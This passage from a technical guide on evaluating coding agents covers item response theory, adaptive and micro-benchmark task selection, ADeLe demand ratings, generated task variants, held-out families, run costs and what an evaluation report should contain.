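where θ is the agent's ability, b is the task's difficulty on the same scale, and a is its discrimination, which sets how sharply success rises with ability. Two tasks of difficulty 1 can behave very differently:

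| Agent's ability | Success if a = 2 | Success if a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 38% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 88% | 62% |
| 3 | 98% | 73% |

The task with a = 2 separates weak agents from strong ones much better. Fisher information, a²p(1 − p), measures how much a result reveals about ability. For an agent of ability 1, it is 1 for the task with a = 2 and 0.0625 for the other task, so one result on the former gives as much information as 16 on the latter. For an agent of ability 3, the Fisher information for the task with a = 2 drops to 0.07, because the agent almost always solves it.

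Adaptive testing uses this to choose tasks one at a time. After each result, the program updates its estimate of the agent's ability and picks the task that gives the most information about an agent at that level. An agent that solves a medium task gets a harder one next. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, estimated the difficulty and discrimination of questions from the results of 102 language models, then tracked six other models during training. On MMLU, adaptive selection used fifty times fewer questions than random selection and gave steadier and more valid measurements. They also found that many questions with low discrimination had wrong answer keys, so the method can help an evaluator find broken tasks.

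*Agent psychometrics* (2026) applies item response theory to coding agents and treats ability as the sum of a model part and a scaffold part. This method predicted results well for combinations of model and scaffold that were not used to fit it. However, a sum cannot represent a scaffold that helps one model and hurts another, and other experiments have found such cases.

A company testing one agent on 63 new families can't fit these models, because fitting them requires results from many agents on the same tasks. The basic version also assumes that results on different tasks are independent once the agent's ability is known. Four variants of the same bug violate this assumption, so counting them as four separate tasks would make the ability estimate look too precise.

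### Informative tasks and representative tasks

A small set of carefully chosen tasks can sometimes stand in for a large benchmark. In *tinyBenchmarks*, Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) used 100 of MMLU's 14,000 questions to estimate models' scores on the full set to within about 2 points on average. They grouped questions that the same earlier models tended to get right or wrong, chose one from each group, and weighted it by the group's size. Their best methods also used item response theory to predict how models would do on the remaining questions.

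The method depends on new models succeeding and failing in the same patterns as old ones. It is also less reliable for comparing models with similar scores. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) tested sets of as few as ten questions and found that no selection method could consistently rank models 3.5 points apart on a harder version of MMLU. Ranking similar models often took 250 questions, and at that size a random sample did about as well as a selected one.

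For agents, the scaffold can also change the pattern of results. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) studied results from eight benchmarks and 33 scaffolds and proposed keeping only tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier attempts had solved. This removed 44% to 70% of the tasks and largely preserved the ranking of agents, but predictions of their scores were much less dependable. When the test included a scaffold that had not been used to select tasks, the best methods still ordered about 90% of pairs correctly, but they explained only 65% of the variation in scores, down from 90%.

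Dropping the easiest and hardest tasks also distorts measures of reliability. An agent that always solves 44% of tasks, never solves 24%, and has a 50% chance on each of the other 32% has a pass^3 of 48% on the whole set. If the filter kept only the uncertain tasks, the agent's pass^3 would be 12.5%.

The choice of tasks therefore depends on the purpose. To estimate a success rate or pass^k for a company's work, the evaluator needs a random sample within each cell. For ranking agents or following one model through training, informative tasks are better, and the evaluator can also consider what each task costs to run. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports that a method that considers both reduced token use about tenfold. A developer who wants to find failures quickly needs tasks that the agent is likely to fail. In *Evaluating More with Less* (2026),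 choosing tasks that a language model rated as difficult revealed failures early, but such a set would underestimate the agent's success rate.

### Rating what a task demands

Test designers can also estimate difficulty from a description of the task, without other agents' results. ADeLe ("annotated demand levels") rates tasks on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural sciences, and how unusual the task is. Each scale runs from 0 to 5 or above, and each level has a written description and three examples. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the consensus of five people.

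A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half of the time on questions whose highest demand is on that scale. Llama-3.1-405B, for instance, had an ability of 4.3 on knowledge of natural sciences. Adding hard questions would lower its average score but barely change its ability. Ability also doesn't depend on which other models take the test, unlike in ordinary item response theory.

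One of the scales, volume, measures how long a person would need to finish a task. Ten simple additions take longer than one and give more chances to make a mistake, but they require no more mathematical skill. In the 756-run design, the volume scale helps to separate long repairs from intricate ones. The evaluator could rate every family on the scales and check that hard tasks in large codebases do not also require more specialist knowledge than hard tasks in small ones.

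Microsoft's *ADeLe* page reports that the ratings predicted success on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o, better than older methods. That figure should be compared with a baseline, because if a model solves 80% of tasks, always predicting success would be right 80% of the time. According to *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, the first version of ADeLe contains no question above level 5, covers only text, and has no scale for work with tools. An evaluator of coding agents would have to write new scales, perhaps for searching a codebase or recovering from a failed command.

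### Where new tasks can come from

Writing every task family by hand is slow, but three existing benchmarks show ways to produce tasks automatically. AndroidWorld, which tests agents in phone apps, uses templates with random values. For example, a template for adding a contact can use a different name and number each time, and a program then checks the phone's state. This produces many versions with little effort, but all versions of a template test the same skill.

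τ²-bench builds some of its customer-service tasks from small parts. A phone problem might combine a switched-off data connection with a roaming setting that is wrong, and each part comes with its own fix and check. The number of parts gives the evaluator a way to adjust difficulty, although two faults that interact may be harder than two that don't.

SWE-rebench collects recent issues from GitHub with an automated pipeline. Real issues are more varied than tasks made from templates, and models trained before an issue appeared cannot have memorised its fix. But this month's issues may be harder than last month's, so a lower score does not necessarily mean that an agent got worse. Keeping some tasks the same from month to month would help separate changes in difficulty from changes in the agent.

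A company could combine these methods by taking recent bugs as seeds and using a program to produce their variants.

### Objections to generated variants

A template filled with a thousand random contacts still tests only one skill, so the evaluator should count families, not versions, when calculating a confidence interval. The 756-run design therefore counts as 63 families from 21 projects.

Variants may also add difficulty unrelated to brittleness, as when `LedgerSuite` replaces the more informative `QuerySet`. Test designers can avoid this by choosing an equally informative name, such as `RecordCollection`. They can also check for added difficulty by randomly assigning developers to the original or the rewritten code and timing them. If developers take longer with the rewritten code, the drop in the agent's performance is partly a normal response to a harder task.

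Once a generator is public, developers can train on its output. Random values stop a model from memorising answers, but it can still practise the template, so the evaluator has to keep whole seeds private. Kelly and colleagues published about 20% of their prompts. In the 756-run design, the evaluator could publish one family per cell, nine in all, and keep 54 private. An agent trained on the public families should score higher on them than on the private ones, but the gap would have a standard error of about 13 points. Comparing it with the gap for an agent released before publication would help to account for differences in difficulty between the two sets. Testing a hosted model sends the private tasks to its provider, so the evaluator should replace some families from time to time.

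Cost is the most practical objection. In Ndzomga's figures, the median cost of a SWE-bench Verified attempt is $3.26, and costs range from $0.08 to $32 depending on the model and scaffold. At the median, 756 runs cost about $2,500. Running each variant only once would cost about $820 and raise the standard error of the overall score only from 5.3 to 5.5 points. However, it would raise the standard error of the rewording effect from 3.2 to 4.5 points and make pass^3 impossible to measure. A single run per variant is therefore reasonable for an evaluator who needs only the average, but not for one who has to decide whether the agent can work unsupervised.

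### What to report

The main result is the success rate in each cell. These are the figures for an imaginary agent, with 84 runs per cell:

| Human time for the repair | 10,000 lines | 100,000 lines | 1 million lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 90% | 87% | 85% |
| One to two hours | 60% | 55% | 50% |
| Eight hours or more | 25% | 20% | 15% |

The rest of the report fits in a second table:

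| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Overall success rate, all cells weighted equally | 54%, with a 95% interval of 45% to 63% from resampling whole projects |
| Spread within families | Standard deviation of 14 points between variants, after subtracting run-to-run luck |
| pass^3 | 44% of variants solved in all three runs |
| Families solved in all 12 runs | 18 of 63 |
| Worst variant type | Reworded request with rewritten code: 49%, compared with 58% for the original |
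| Agent | Exact model, scaffold version, settings, time and cost limits, test dates |
| Grading | Grader version, share of attempts graded, excluded tasks and reasons |

The equal weighting comes from the test suite's design and may not match anyone's workload. If 70% of the company's bugs are easy, 25% medium and 5% hard, with the three codebase sizes equally common, the expected success rate is 76%, not 54%.

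The spread within families needs the correction for luck because three runs give only a rough success rate for each variant. For the same reason, the lowest observed rate in a family tends to be too low. If an agent has an 80% chance of success on each of a task's four variants, the lowest of the four observed rates will average only 56%. Reporting the variant type with the lowest success rate across all 63 families largely avoids this, since each type has 189 runs.

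The test dates matter because a provider can change a hosted model without notice. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard team recommends repeating the evaluation at regular intervals to catch such changes. The evaluator can do this by rerunning the same 252 variants, on which the suite is most precise.
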